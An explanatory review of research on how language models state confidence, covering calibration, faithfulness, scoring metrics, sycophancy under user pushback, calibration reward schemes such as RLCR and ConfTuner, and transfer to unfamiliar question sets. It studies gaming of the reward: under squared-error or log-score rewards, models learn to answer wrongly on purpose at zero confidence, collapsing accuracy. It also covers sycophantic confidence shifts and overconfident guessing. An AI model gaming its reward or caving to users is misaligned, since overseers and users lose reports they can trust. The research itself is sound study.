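# How well trained uncertainty expressions hold up under pressure, reframing and unfamiliar topics

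## What uncertainty expressions are and how robustness is measured

Language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text by predicting it one fragment at a time. Their answers often include uncertainty expressions, which indicate how far to trust the answer. An uncertainty expression can be a number ("70% confident") or a hedge, a word or phrase that weakens a claim, such as "probably" or "I think". The number a model writes for how likely its answer is to be right is its stated confidence, which many researchers call "verbalized confidence".

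Suppose a user asks when the Suez Canal opened, and the assistant answers that it was very probably 1869. The user objects that it was surely 1859. The assistant replies that 1869 is possible but not certain, and that the user may well be right. It still gives the same date, but with much less confidence. The canal did open in 1869 (digging began in 1859), but whether the assistant was wrong to back down depends partly on the user's evidence. A hunch would have given it little reason to do so, while a quotation from an encyclopedia would have given it a good one, even if the quotation turned out to be mistaken. The error may also have been in the first answer, since "very probably" was too confident if the model would have answered 1859 five times out of ten when asked the same question.

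### How a chat model comes to hedge

A chat model starts with pretraining, in which developers adjust its internal numbers until it predicts the next fragment of text well across a huge body of human writing. It learns to hedge from this text, and its hedges need not reflect doubt. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model (318 million parameters) only on Classical Chinese texts, with no later fine-tuning. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a passage, averaged 2.39 times higher for invented historical events than for real ones, so the model distinguished the two internally. Yet it used phrases such as "I do not know" more often on familiar kinds of question (8.3%) than on unfamiliar ones (3.5%). A plausible explanation is that it copied a convention from the old texts, in which officials often open with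 "this foolish minister does not know" and then give a full and confident answer. The difference in hedging rates comes from seven snapshots of a single training run, and Chen and colleagues call it only suggestive.

Modern text also has conventions for expressing uncertainty. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) counted percentages in several collections of writing. They found "100" unusually common in newspaper articles, where people vow that they are certain, and "50" more common in books and Reddit comments than in scientific papers. The most frequent hedges in those collections also tended to be the most frequent in commercial chat models' answers, though people outside the companies can't tell whether the models were trained on those collections.

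Developers then fine-tune the model on example conversations. Many also use reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring replies more likely. The scores often come from a second model trained on human preferences. Both steps seem to favor sounding sure. In three of four fine-tuning datasets, Ulmer and colleagues found more phrases that strengthen a claim than phrases that weaken one, although many phrases were ambiguous. They also review work in which the scoring models gave lower scores to weakened statements. Numbers may behave differently from words. In a 2023 study they cite, Tian and others found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made written percentages better calibrated but made the probabilities that the model gave to its own words less well calibrated.

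Researchers can also train the expression itself. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 on its own answers, each paired with the model's success rate on that type of question. Prompting a model for its confidence takes less work and is more common. Ulmer and colleagues found that 78% of the 53 papers they surveyed simply did this. Much of the evidence on rewording and user pressure therefore comes from models that were not trained for calibration, and their failures are weak evidence about calibration-trained models.

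The confidence percentage a model writes may be largely a matter of style. For questions that open models had answered, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, retrieved ten training texts resembling the question and answer and ten resembling the request for a confidence score. They estimated which texts had more influence on the model's number by checking whether learning from a text would push the model in the same direction as learning to write that number. For OLMo2-13B, texts about the subject had more influence only 0.78 times as often as texts about confidence. For the smaller OLMo2-7B, the ratio was 1.42. Single influence scores are noisy, and the search matched texts by shared words, so a ratio below 1 is only a warning sign.

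### Calibration and faithfulness

A model's stated confidence is calibrated if, at every level p, the answers given that level are right a fraction p of the time:

Pr(answer is right | stated confidence = p) = p

Faithfulness compares the same expression with the model's internal confidence, meaning an estimate of its uncertainty from something other than what it writes. The usual formula comes from Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*:

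faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − internal confidence|

The average is taken over the claims in a reply. A claim's decisiveness is the probability that a reader would assign to it based only on the reply. If the reply gives a percentage, that is the probability, but if it uses words, a human or machine judge has to estimate it. These estimates are rough because people use and understand the same word differently. According to studies that Ulmer and colleagues cite, "possible" can mean anything from 17% to 89%.

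Calibration and faithfulness can each hold without the other. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) point out in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that a model that gets 60% of its answers right and writes "60%" after every one is perfectly calibrated. But the model is not faithful if, for half of the questions, it gives the same answer every time it is asked, while its answers to the rest vary, because the constant figure hides that difference. An example in *Mind the Generation Process* (2025) illustrates the reverse case. A model answers "3" to "1 + 1 = ?" in eight samples out of ten, so writing "80% confident" would report that agreement exactly. Over a whole set of such questions, though, the model would be poorly calibrated, because it would attach 80% to answers that are never right.

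Developers say they want both properties. Anthropic writes in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), under the single heading "Calibrated", that Claude should hold calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. OpenAI (2025) writes in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, that the assistant should be forthright about its knowledge and confidence.

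For a reader deciding whether to act on an answer, calibration is more useful than faithfulness. Faithfulness matters because it may help calibration carry over to new topics. Yona, Geva and Matias worry that a model could learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question contains a rare name. On a quiz where rare names go with wrong answers, the shortcut would look like good calibration. It would fail on a topic full of rare names that the model has learned well. An expression that draws on internal confidence is more likely to stay calibrated on the new topic, provided that the internal confidence does too.

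### Three estimates of internal confidence

Nobody can observe internal confidence directly, and researchers estimate it in three ways.

- **Agreement among repeated samples.** The researcher asks the same question many times. Yona, Aharoni and Geva drew 20 extra answers and took the share that did not contradict the original one.
- **Token probabilities.** These are the probabilities that the model assigns to each fragment of text as it writes. They are cheap to collect, but Lin and colleagues note that they measure uncertainty about wording as well as about the claim: a fact with many possible phrasings can give each phrasing a low probability.
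- **Hidden states.** These are the model's internal activations. A common tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to read a quantity such as likely correctness from them. A probe trained on right and wrong answers is partly a measure of accuracy, which blurs the line between faithfulness and calibration.

Estimates of a model's internal confidence can differ for the same text. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) applied one method of each type to the written reasoning of models trained to work through problems at length but not trained for calibration. Across individual reasoning steps, the rank correlation between decisive wording and internal confidence was 0.445 when confidence was estimated from token probabilities, 0.210 from hidden states and 0.163 from repeated sampling.

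One of their models, QwQ-32B, illustrates the problem. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, its average decisiveness was 0.545. Its internal confidence was 0.607, 0.700 or 0.820, depending on the method, and it got 11% of the questions right. The model therefore hedged too much relative to all three internal estimates, but far too little relative to its actual accuracy. The three estimates are not strictly comparable, since the token-based score depends on an arbitrary rescaling, but this does not explain the rank correlations. Whenever a model is found to be "unfaithful", readers need to know which estimate of internal confidence was used.

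### Scoring a set of answers

Three scores recur throughout this literature. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into groups by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy of group − average confidence of group|

The Brier score is the mean of (stated confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The best possible score is 0. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 1 when every right answer received higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 when confidence separates them no better than chance.

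Suppose a model gives 200 answers. It states 90% confidence in the first hundred, of which 60 are right, and 50% in the other hundred, of which 50 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.30 and 0, so ECE is 0.15. In the 90% group, each right answer scores 0.01 and each wrong one 0.81, for an average of 0.33. Every answer in the 50% group scores 0.25. The Brier score is the mean of the two groups' averages, 0.29. The table also shows two other ways of labeling the same 200 answers.

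| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 50% | 0.15 | 0.290 | 0.55 |
| 55% for every answer | 0 | 0.248 | 0.50 |
| 60% and 50% | 0 | 0.245 | 0.55 |

The constant 55% has a perfect ECE, because 110 of the 200 answers are right, but it doesn't help the reader decide which ones to trust. It also has a better Brier score than the original labels, because their overconfidence worsened the score more than their extra information improved it. Changing 90% to 60% removes the calibration error without changing AUROC, because the answers stay in the same order.

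Real systems show the same split. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares the probabilities written by a forecasting model, EF-8B, with those from a probe on its hidden states. The two sorted right from wrong forecasts almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. But the written probabilities were less well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.093 compared with 0.044 for the probe. Forecasts that the model put at 93% came true only 70% of the time.

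Yona, Geva and Matias simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 and an error rate of 25%. Cutting the error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers meant also withholding 52% of the correct ones. They put the usual AUROC for factual questions at 0.70 to 0.85.

### Three tests of robustness

An uncertainty expression is robust if it goes on doing its job when conditions change. What that requires depends on what has changed.

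**New topics.** This test measures whether the expression stays accurate under distribution shift, meaning a difference between the questions a model was trained on and those it is now asked. ECE alone is a poor guide because it can change even when the model's behavior doesn't. A model that always writes 55% has an ECE of 0 on a topic where it gets 55% right, and 0.25 on a topic where it gets 30% right. A fair test therefore also reports AUROC or the Brier score, and compares the model with a constant guess. EF-8B's written probabilities had an ECE of 0.178 on one unfamiliar source of questions, and on another their AUROC fell to 0.587, not far above chance.

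**Irrelevant changes of wording.** A model's stated confidence should stay the same when a prompt changes in a way that has no bearing on the answer. Ulmer and colleagues gave six commercial chat models the same 250 trivia questions while varying the role the model had to play, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a suspect under interrogation. Calibration varied widely between roles. The comparison is cleanest when the answer stays the same, because a model that switches answers is expressing confidence in a different claim. New wording can also shift the model's internal confidence, in which case a faithful expression will change too, and the instability comes from the internal confidence rather than the choice of words.

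**When a user objects.** Robust confidence should still change in response to good evidence, and a user's objection can be evidence. In the canal example, suppose the assistant starts with 70% confidence in 1869. If users object to wrong answers three times as often as to right ones, Bayes' rule turns odds of 7 to 3 into 7 to 9, so confidence should fall to about 44%. If users object equally often to right and wrong answers, confidence should stay at 70%. The proper response to a bare "surely not" therefore depends on how well informed such objections usually are, which a model can seldom determine during a conversation.

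Sycophancy is movement toward the user's view beyond what the user's evidence justifies. *BASIL* (2025) measures it by comparing a model's shift with the shift that consistent Bayesian updating would produce, which doesn't require knowing the true answer. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, likewise judge a change by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer proves correct. This is the right standard, and under it an assistant that moves toward the claims in a misleading encyclopedia has done nothing wrong.

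Their results also show why testing resistance alone is misleading. They gave several chat models suggested answers, half of which were correct suggestions on questions the model had first got wrong. When the suggestion came from the user, Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When it came from a source described as reliable, they adopted it 27% and 98% of the time. Opus 5 looks much sturdier on resistance alone, but it hardly distinguishes a trustworthy source from a user's say-so. Shapira and colleagues counted changed answers, but in the canal exchange the answer never changed. A test of the expression therefore has to record the model's confidence before and after the user speaks, once when the user merely objects and once when the user gives good evidence.

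## Theory: what calibration training rewards and what it cannot guarantee

### Why ordinary training favors confident answers

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 20% chance of guessing someone's birth year, a guess earns 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so guessing is always the better choice. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare this to a school exam. A model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure, so developers who choose between models by score will keep the one that guesses.

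Released models show the effect. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. The researchers also found that the vast majority of the popular benchmarks they checked use right-or-wrong grading.

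Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code commonly uses the same grading as its reward. That reward doesn't depend on stated confidence, so a lucky guess labeled "99%" gets the same reward as one labeled "30%", and the reward does not discourage overconfidence.

Training on human preferences can raise the confidence scores a model gives, because the reward model that rates its replies can favor high scores. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) made two copies of the same reply and added a random confidence score to each, between 7 and 10 on one copy and between 0 and 3 on the other. The reward models consistently rated the copy with the higher score above the other, whether the reply itself was good or bad. They also compared two small open models before and after preference training. Afterward, both models' confidence scores on multiple-choice questions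 clustered near the top of the scale.

Preference datasets seldom contain confidence scores, so the bias probably carries over from ordinary prose, perhaps from human annotators' dislike of hedges. Leng and colleagues partly corrected it by training a reward model further to prefer high confidence scores on good replies and low confidence scores on bad ones. Llama3-8B's ECE on grade-school math problems was 6.44 percentage points lower after training with the corrected reward model than after standard training.

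### A reward for honest confidence

A more direct approach is to make the reward depend on the stated confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, do this in a method called RLCR, for "reinforcement learning with calibration rewards". The model reasons about a question, gives an answer, writes an analysis of what could be wrong with it, and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

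reward = correctness − (q − correctness)²

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The subtracted term is the Brier score for a single answer. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The second term in the last expression is a penalty for misstating the chance of being right, and it is zero only when q equals p. For any given answer, reporting q = p therefore maximizes the expected reward. That reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be right.

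Suppose p is 0.6. A model that states 0.6 earns an average reward of 0.36. If it states 0.9, it earns 0.36 − 0.09 = 0.27. Stating 0.3 also earns 0.27, because the penalty is the same for overconfidence and underconfidence of the same size. If the model finds a better answer, with a 90% chance of being right, and states 0.9, it earns 0.81.

### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

The squared-error term would not work alone. Without the correctness term, an answer with honestly stated confidence p earns −p(1 − p) on average, which is −0.24 when p is 0.6. A model could instead give every question an answer that is certain to be wrong, state zero confidence, and earn the maximum reward of 0 with perfect calibration.

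Adding a correctness term removes this loophole only if the term is large enough compared with the penalty. The table gives the average reward for an honest statement of confidence under four schemes. The last scheme replaces the squared error with the log score, another standard way to grade probabilities. The log score adds the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome.

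| Chance of being right | Squared error only | RLCR | RLCR with squared error doubled | Correctness plus log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (deliberately wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.16 | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| 0.6 | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

RLCR is the only one of the four under which a real attempt always earns a higher expected reward than a deliberate error. If the squared error is doubled, a deliberate error earns more whenever the model's chance of being right is below 50%. With the log score, the threshold is about 65%. Damani and colleagues trace the difference to how much more a scoring rule penalizes a right answer than a wrong one at the same low confidence q. The correctness bonus must be at least as large as that gap. For the squared error, the gap is (1 − q)² − q² = 1 − 2q, which is never more than 1. For the log score,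 the gap grows without limit as q approaches 0, so no finite bonus is enough.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out the general conditions. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer given with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. Both are smooth functions, and f′ and g′ are their slopes. A model cannot gain by answering badly on purpose if and only if

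- f′(c) ÷ (c − 1) and g′(c) ÷ c are equal at every c;
- their common value is never positive;
- as c approaches 0, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

The first two conditions make honest confidence optimal, and if the common value is always negative, it is the only optimum. The third prevents a model from earning more by being wrong. As an honest model's chance of being right rises, its average reward changes at the rate f(c) − g(c). If wrong answers earn more than right ones at the lowest confidence levels, the model loses reward as it begins to improve, and may do better by getting every answer wrong.

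RLCR only just meets the third condition, since correct and incorrect answers both earn 0 at zero confidence. It therefore gives little incentive to improve on very hard questions. Raising the chance of success from 5% to 10% adds 0.05 to the average reward under plain right-or-wrong grading, but only 0.0075 under RLCR. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, this lowered accuracy only slightly. Qwen 2.5 (3B), a small open model, solved 31.2% of the hardest problems in one mathematics set after RLCR-style training, compared with 32.3% after training for correctness alone.

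The exploitable rewards did much more damage to the same model. With the squared error or the log score alone, its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four datasets. With the squared error doubled, accuracy barely moved on one mathematics set but fell to zero on another. On questions about supplied paragraphs, it fell from 63% to 53% for easy questions and from 21% to 10% for hard ones, which fits the theory that the model gives up where its chances are poor. Late in training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with confidence 0.

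For a user, "Unknown" may be better than a bad guess, and Kalai and colleagues want tests to reward abstaining. They propose stating the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −3, answering makes sense only above 75% confidence. The doubled squared error instead sets a 50% threshold that nobody chose, and the collapse to zero on the second mathematics set went further than even that threshold justifies. The model could solve about half of the easy problems there, so at least some of them must have been worth attempting.

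Tan and colleagues prove that these two approaches are closely connected, because averaging announced-penalty quizzes over many thresholds produces rewards that a model can't exploit. RLCR is one such average. It works as if an examiner drew a threshold t at random between 0 and 1 and counted the answer only if the stated confidence was above t. A right answer then earns 2(1 − t), and a wrong one loses 2t. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average gain from counting it is 2(p − t), which is positive exactly when p is above t. Stating p makes the answer count in only those cases, so it gives the model the highest average reward.

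### Training the confidence tokens directly

Reinforcement learning isn't the only way to use the squared error. ConfTuner, a fine-tuning method from Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, works on the probabilities behind the written number. After the model has written its answer and the word "Confidence:", the method reads off the probability it gives to each of the tokens 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 100. Call these probabilities w₀ to w₁₀₀. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

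loss = Σ wᵢ × (correctness − i/100)²

This loss is the average squared error over all the numbers the model might have written. If the answer is wrong, weight on "99" adds a lot to the loss and weight on "5" adds almost nothing. Li and colleagues prove that the average loss is lowest when the model puts all its weight on the number closest to its true chance of being right. An answer with a 66.7% chance should get "67". Because every possible number enters the loss, the model gets a signal about "30" even if it would almost never write it.

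The method needs only right and wrong labels, but a theorem about the lowest possible loss doesn't ensure that training reaches it. Li and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts. On new questions from the same set, ECE fell from 0.48 to 0.04 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.68 to 0.10 for Ministral-8B. For Qwen2.5-7B, it fell only from 0.63 to 0.42 with the same loss and data.

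### Why reinforcement learning stops short of the optimum

Reinforcement learning can only shift probability among the replies that a model already produces. In the idealized update that *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes, a reply's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by an exponential of its reward, so a reply that starts with zero probability stays at zero.

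This matters because most models start with a very narrow range of confidence values. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten replies per question from three open models on a set of mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the replies stated a confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers also clustered at high values. They prove that the push on each value is proportional to how often the model samples it:

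push on value i = (probability of value i) × (average reward of value i − average reward overall)

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and a model can state its confidence only as "95%" or "30%". If the model writes each half the time, training pushes it toward "30%" with a strength of about 0.106. If it writes "30%" once in a hundred times, the push is about 0.004, or 25 times weaker, even though "30%" is better by the same margin in both cases.

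When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise. The model changed how often it gave each of a few common confidence values until its average confidence roughly matched its accuracy, but it did not learn to give its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. This behavior is close to that of the constant-guess model in the previous section.

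To fix this, they broaden the range before reinforcement learning starts. They sample 50 replies per question and give each one a target halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the reply's score, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. With a success rate of 60%, right answers get a target of 80% and wrong ones 30%, so the average target is still 60%. The model then trains on equal numbers of replies for each target value. Across 16 benchmarks, this extra stage improved both calibration and discrimination for all five reinforcement learning methods they tried.

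Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, report a similar clustering on both mathematics and code. They measured how many equally common values would give the same degree of concentration, and found a single-digit number both for a model trained with RLCR and for one trained on correctness alone. A model that only ever says 60% or 90% can still be well calibrated if it is right 60% and 90% of the time. But when right and wrong answers share the same few values, users can't tell them apart by confidence.

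Fan and colleagues attribute the problem to writing the confidence number as text. Training gives the whole reply a single score, which doesn't indicate whether a sampled 0.8 should have been slightly higher or lower. Their alternative, CREDO, reserves two special tokens and calculates confidence from the relative probabilities the model assigns to them. This value can vary smoothly, and training can adjust it directly. CREDO had the best accuracy and calibration of the methods they compared. But software has to read the number from the model's probabilities, so users see it only if the interface displays it, and the model's prose may still sound certain.

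Token probabilities have a similar problem. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, trained Qwen3 models to choose among fixed options and measured confidence as the probability of the chosen option. After reinforcement learning for correctness, that probability was usually near 1, because the model had already chosen an option in its written reasoning and was only copying it. Its sampled replies included no well-calibrated ones that training could reinforce. On commonsense questions, supervised fine-tuning on the right option, without any reasoning, gave the smallest model a lower ECE than reinforcement learning did (0.07 compared with 0.24), but also lower accuracy (69% compared with 74%).

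These difficulties concern how training reaches the optimum, so better methods may well overcome them. A different problem would remain even if a model reached the optimum.

### The guarantee covers only the training distribution

The p in the RLCR derivation is the chance that an answer is right, given the information the model uses to set its confidence, and the theorem holds whatever that information is. If a model uses only the topic of a question, its best policy is to state its average success rate on that topic, which makes it calibrated on the questions it trained on. Li and colleagues' proof likewise assumes that all examples come from a single distribution, so neither result guarantees calibration on a different mix of questions.

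Imagine a model learning to add numbers. Half of its training questions are long sums, each with a 20% chance of being right, and half are short sums, each with a 90% chance. One version of the model reads its own uncertainty, perhaps by registering how shaky each carried digit is. Another reads only the length of the question and has learned to write "20%" after long sums and "90%" after short ones. Both write the same numbers, so both earn the same average RLCR reward:

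½ × 0.2² + ½ × 0.9² = 0.425

No score computed from these answers and confidence statements can distinguish the two. Which one the model learns depends on which is easier to learn, and length is very easy to detect.

Suppose both versions now get long but easy sums, such as 4,000,000,000 + 3,000,000,000, which the model gets right 90% of the time. The version that bases its confidence on its own uncertainty reports 90%, while the version that bases it on length still reports 20%, giving it an ECE of 0.70 on these questions. On short but hard sums, perhaps in an unfamiliar number base, the length-based version would make the more dangerous error of overconfidence, still reporting 90% if the model got only 20% right.

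| Kind of sum | In training? | Actually right | Reads own uncertainty | Reads length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, hard | Yes | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Short, easy | Yes | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Long, easy | No | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| Short, hard | No | 20% | 20% | 90% |

The table also shows that training on long easy sums and short hard ones would separate the two. If all four kinds were equally common, length would carry no information. A version that relies on length could then do no better than write "55%" every time, for an average reward of 0.55² = 0.3025, while the version that reads its own uncertainty would still earn 0.425. In general, the reward lost by relying on a surface feature equals the variance of p among questions that share that feature, so a few exceptions create only weak pressure to stop relying on it. If 5% of long sums were easy, ignoring them would reduce the average reward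 per long sum by only 0.023, and noisy training might never correct this.

The same reasoning applies to any shortcut, including rare names, topics and the phrasing of a question. For each one, the training data needs questions that look alike but differ widely in how often the model answers them correctly. Damani and colleagues did something close to this for one feature, the number of paragraphs supplied with a question. They removed zero, one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer it but always supplied eight in total, so the number didn't reveal which questions were answerable. A model could still learn to check whether the paragraphs contain the evidence, which is sensible for those questions but would be little help with trivia that it must answer from memory.

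The choice of training labels can also encourage the shortcut. Lin and colleagues' GPT-3 experiment used the success rate for each type of question as the target, so a model could fit the targets perfectly by recognizing only the type. RLCR and ConfTuner use labels based on whether each individual answer was right, which at least reward a model for finding differences within a type.

The theory allows trained models to rely on shortcuts but doesn't imply that they do, so only experiments can show how much calibration carries over to unfamiliar questions. RLCR improved calibration on several unfamiliar question sets, and ConfTuner lowered Llama-3.1-8B's ECE on all four that Li and colleagues tried. But the improvement was uneven. ECE after training was 0.04 on trivia questions, 0.13 on grade-school math and 0.20 on questions designed to elicit common misconceptions.

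The training distribution also includes the form of the conversation. RLCR and ConfTuner grade a confidence statement that follows a single question, with no objection from the user. A model could earn the maximum reward under either method and still lower its confidence from 70% to 30% the first time a user objects without giving a reason. To reward a better response, developers would need training conversations in which some objecting users are well informed and others are guessing, and would need to grade the confidence the model states after the objection.

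## Training on one domain and testing on another

### Arithmetic with GPT-3

The usual way to test transfer is to train a model to state its confidence on one kind of question, then score its confidence statements on another. Lin and colleagues ran an early test in 2022, using arithmetic and the largest version of GPT-3. GPT-3's strengths and weaknesses in arithmetic are so unlike a person's that it could not do well by copying human expressions of doubt.

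The experiment used 21 kinds of arithmetic problem, most of them split into levels by the number of digits and the way the numbers were written. The training set consisted of addition, subtraction and related tasks such as rounding. The target confidence for each level was GPT-3's success rate on it, so if GPT-3 solved 19% of the problems at one level, it was trained to write "19%" after every answer there, right or wrong. The answers stayed fixed, so training could improve only the confidence statements.

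One test set, "multiply-divide", had harder problems with a single right answer. The other, "multi-answer", had problems such as "Name any prime number below 208". GPT-3's median accuracy was 65% on the multi-answer problems, compared with 21% on the training problems. The table gives the Brier score and a calibration error that resembles ECE but uses groups of equal size. Lower is better on both.

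| Source of confidence | Multi-answer: Brier | Multi-answer: calibration error | Multiply-divide: Brier | Multiply-divide: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage (trained) | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Probability of "True" after the answer (trained) | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
| Probability of the answer's own tokens (untrained) | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
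| Constant guess | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

The constant guess is the single percentage that scored best on the training problems. The published scores imply that it was about 26%, and that GPT-3 solved about 58% of the multi-answer problems and 18% of the multiply-divide problems. The best constant for each set, chosen with knowledge of GPT-3's accuracy on it, would have scored 0.244 on multi-answer and 0.146 on multiply-divide. The stated percentages scored better than that constant on multi-answer, so they carried information about which answers were more likely to be right. On multiply-divide they scored slightly worse than either constant, and the untrained token probabilities scored best.

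GPT-3 was still underconfident on the multi-answer problems, perhaps partly because it seemed to write only percentages that had appeared as training targets. When Lin and colleagues trained it on multiply-divide instead, where targets above 50% were rare, its Brier score on the multi-answer problems was 0.363, compared with 0.401 for a constant guess.

They also trained a version to express confidence in words, using five names such as "john" and "sam", each standing for a range of probabilities. They chose arbitrary names because these worked very slightly better than "low" or "high". The names did not previously express levels of confidence, so GPT-3 must have learned their use from the training examples. This version did worse than percentages on the multi-answer problems (0.290) but better on multiply-divide (0.127), so neither form of expression transferred better in general.

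GPT-3 could have learned a simple rule, such as giving low confidence whenever the numbers are long. To test this, Lin and colleagues trained a small statistical model to predict the same targets from the number of digits, the operation and the number format. It scored 0.297 on the multi-answer problems and 0.177 on multiply-divide, worse than GPT-3 with either words or percentages, although the words version was better by only 0.007 on the multi-answer problems.

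This rules out three crude cues, but GPT-3 could still have relied on how a question looks. The small model couldn't learn anything about multiplication from a training set that contained none, whereas GPT-3 may have learned in pretraining that naming a number larger than 100 is easy. In another test, 50 examples placed in the prompt worked almost as well as fine-tuning. So few examples can't teach much about arithmetic, which suggests that GPT-3 was using features it already had. Those features could have tracked its own uncertainty or the general difficulty of a question type.

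### From supplied paragraphs to six other question sets

Arithmetic problems all look much alike, and Damani and colleagues tested a larger change of domain. They used RLCR, the reward for honest confidence described in the previous section, to train Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions with supplied paragraphs, then tested it on trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

The model trained with RLCR had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.03 on HotpotQA and an average of 0.21 across the six other datasets. On those six, the average was 0.40 before training and 0.46 after reinforcement learning for correctness alone. RLCR therefore roughly halved the original error on unfamiliar questions, but the error was still seven times as large as on HotpotQA.

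The table lists the test sets in order of the RLCR model's accuracy. The last column is the score of a model that always writes "44%", the RLCR model's accuracy on held-out questions built like its training questions, with some of the evidence removed.

| Test set | Accuracy | ECE before training | ECE after RLCR | AUROC after RLCR | Brier after RLCR | Brier of constant 44% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
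| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12% | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| GPQA (expert science) | 42% | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA, evidence removed | 44% | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 45% | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 61% | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| HotpotQA, evidence complete | 62% | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
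| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 86% | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91% | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.30 |

The two largest errors run in opposite directions. The model was right only 12% of the time on SimpleQA, which leaves little room for underconfidence, so its error of 0.34 there is mostly overconfidence. It was right 91% of the time on CommonsenseQA, so its error of 0.30 there is mostly underconfidence. If nearly all the error on each set runs one way, the model's average confidence was about 46% on SimpleQA and 61% on CommonsenseQA. Confidence then differed by only about 15 points while accuracy differed by 79, so the model lowered its confidence on the harder questions far too little.

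Its ability to rank answers held up much better. AUROC averaged 0.68 on the six unfamiliar sets and was 0.69 on HotpotQA. Within most of these sets, a user could still tell which answers deserved more trust, even where the percentages were too high or too low overall.

RLCR's average Brier score on the six unfamiliar sets was 0.21, better than the 0.26 from a constant guess. Its advantage came from TriviaQA, GSM8K and CommonsenseQA. The constant guess scored better on SimpleQA and GPQA.

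CommonsenseQA also shows how a low ECE can arise by accident. The model trained only for correctness had an ECE of 0.09 there, much better than RLCR's 0.30, but only because it stated 85% to 100% confidence on practically every question in every set and these questions happened to be easy. Its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance.

In these experiments, calibration was often worse outside the training domain, but this depended on the starting model. OLMo-2-7B performed much like Qwen2.5-7B, with an ECE of 0.09 on HotpotQA and 0.20 on the unfamiliar sets. Qwen3-8B was better calibrated on the unfamiliar sets (ECE 0.17) than on HotpotQA (0.23), and its AUROC was higher on them too.

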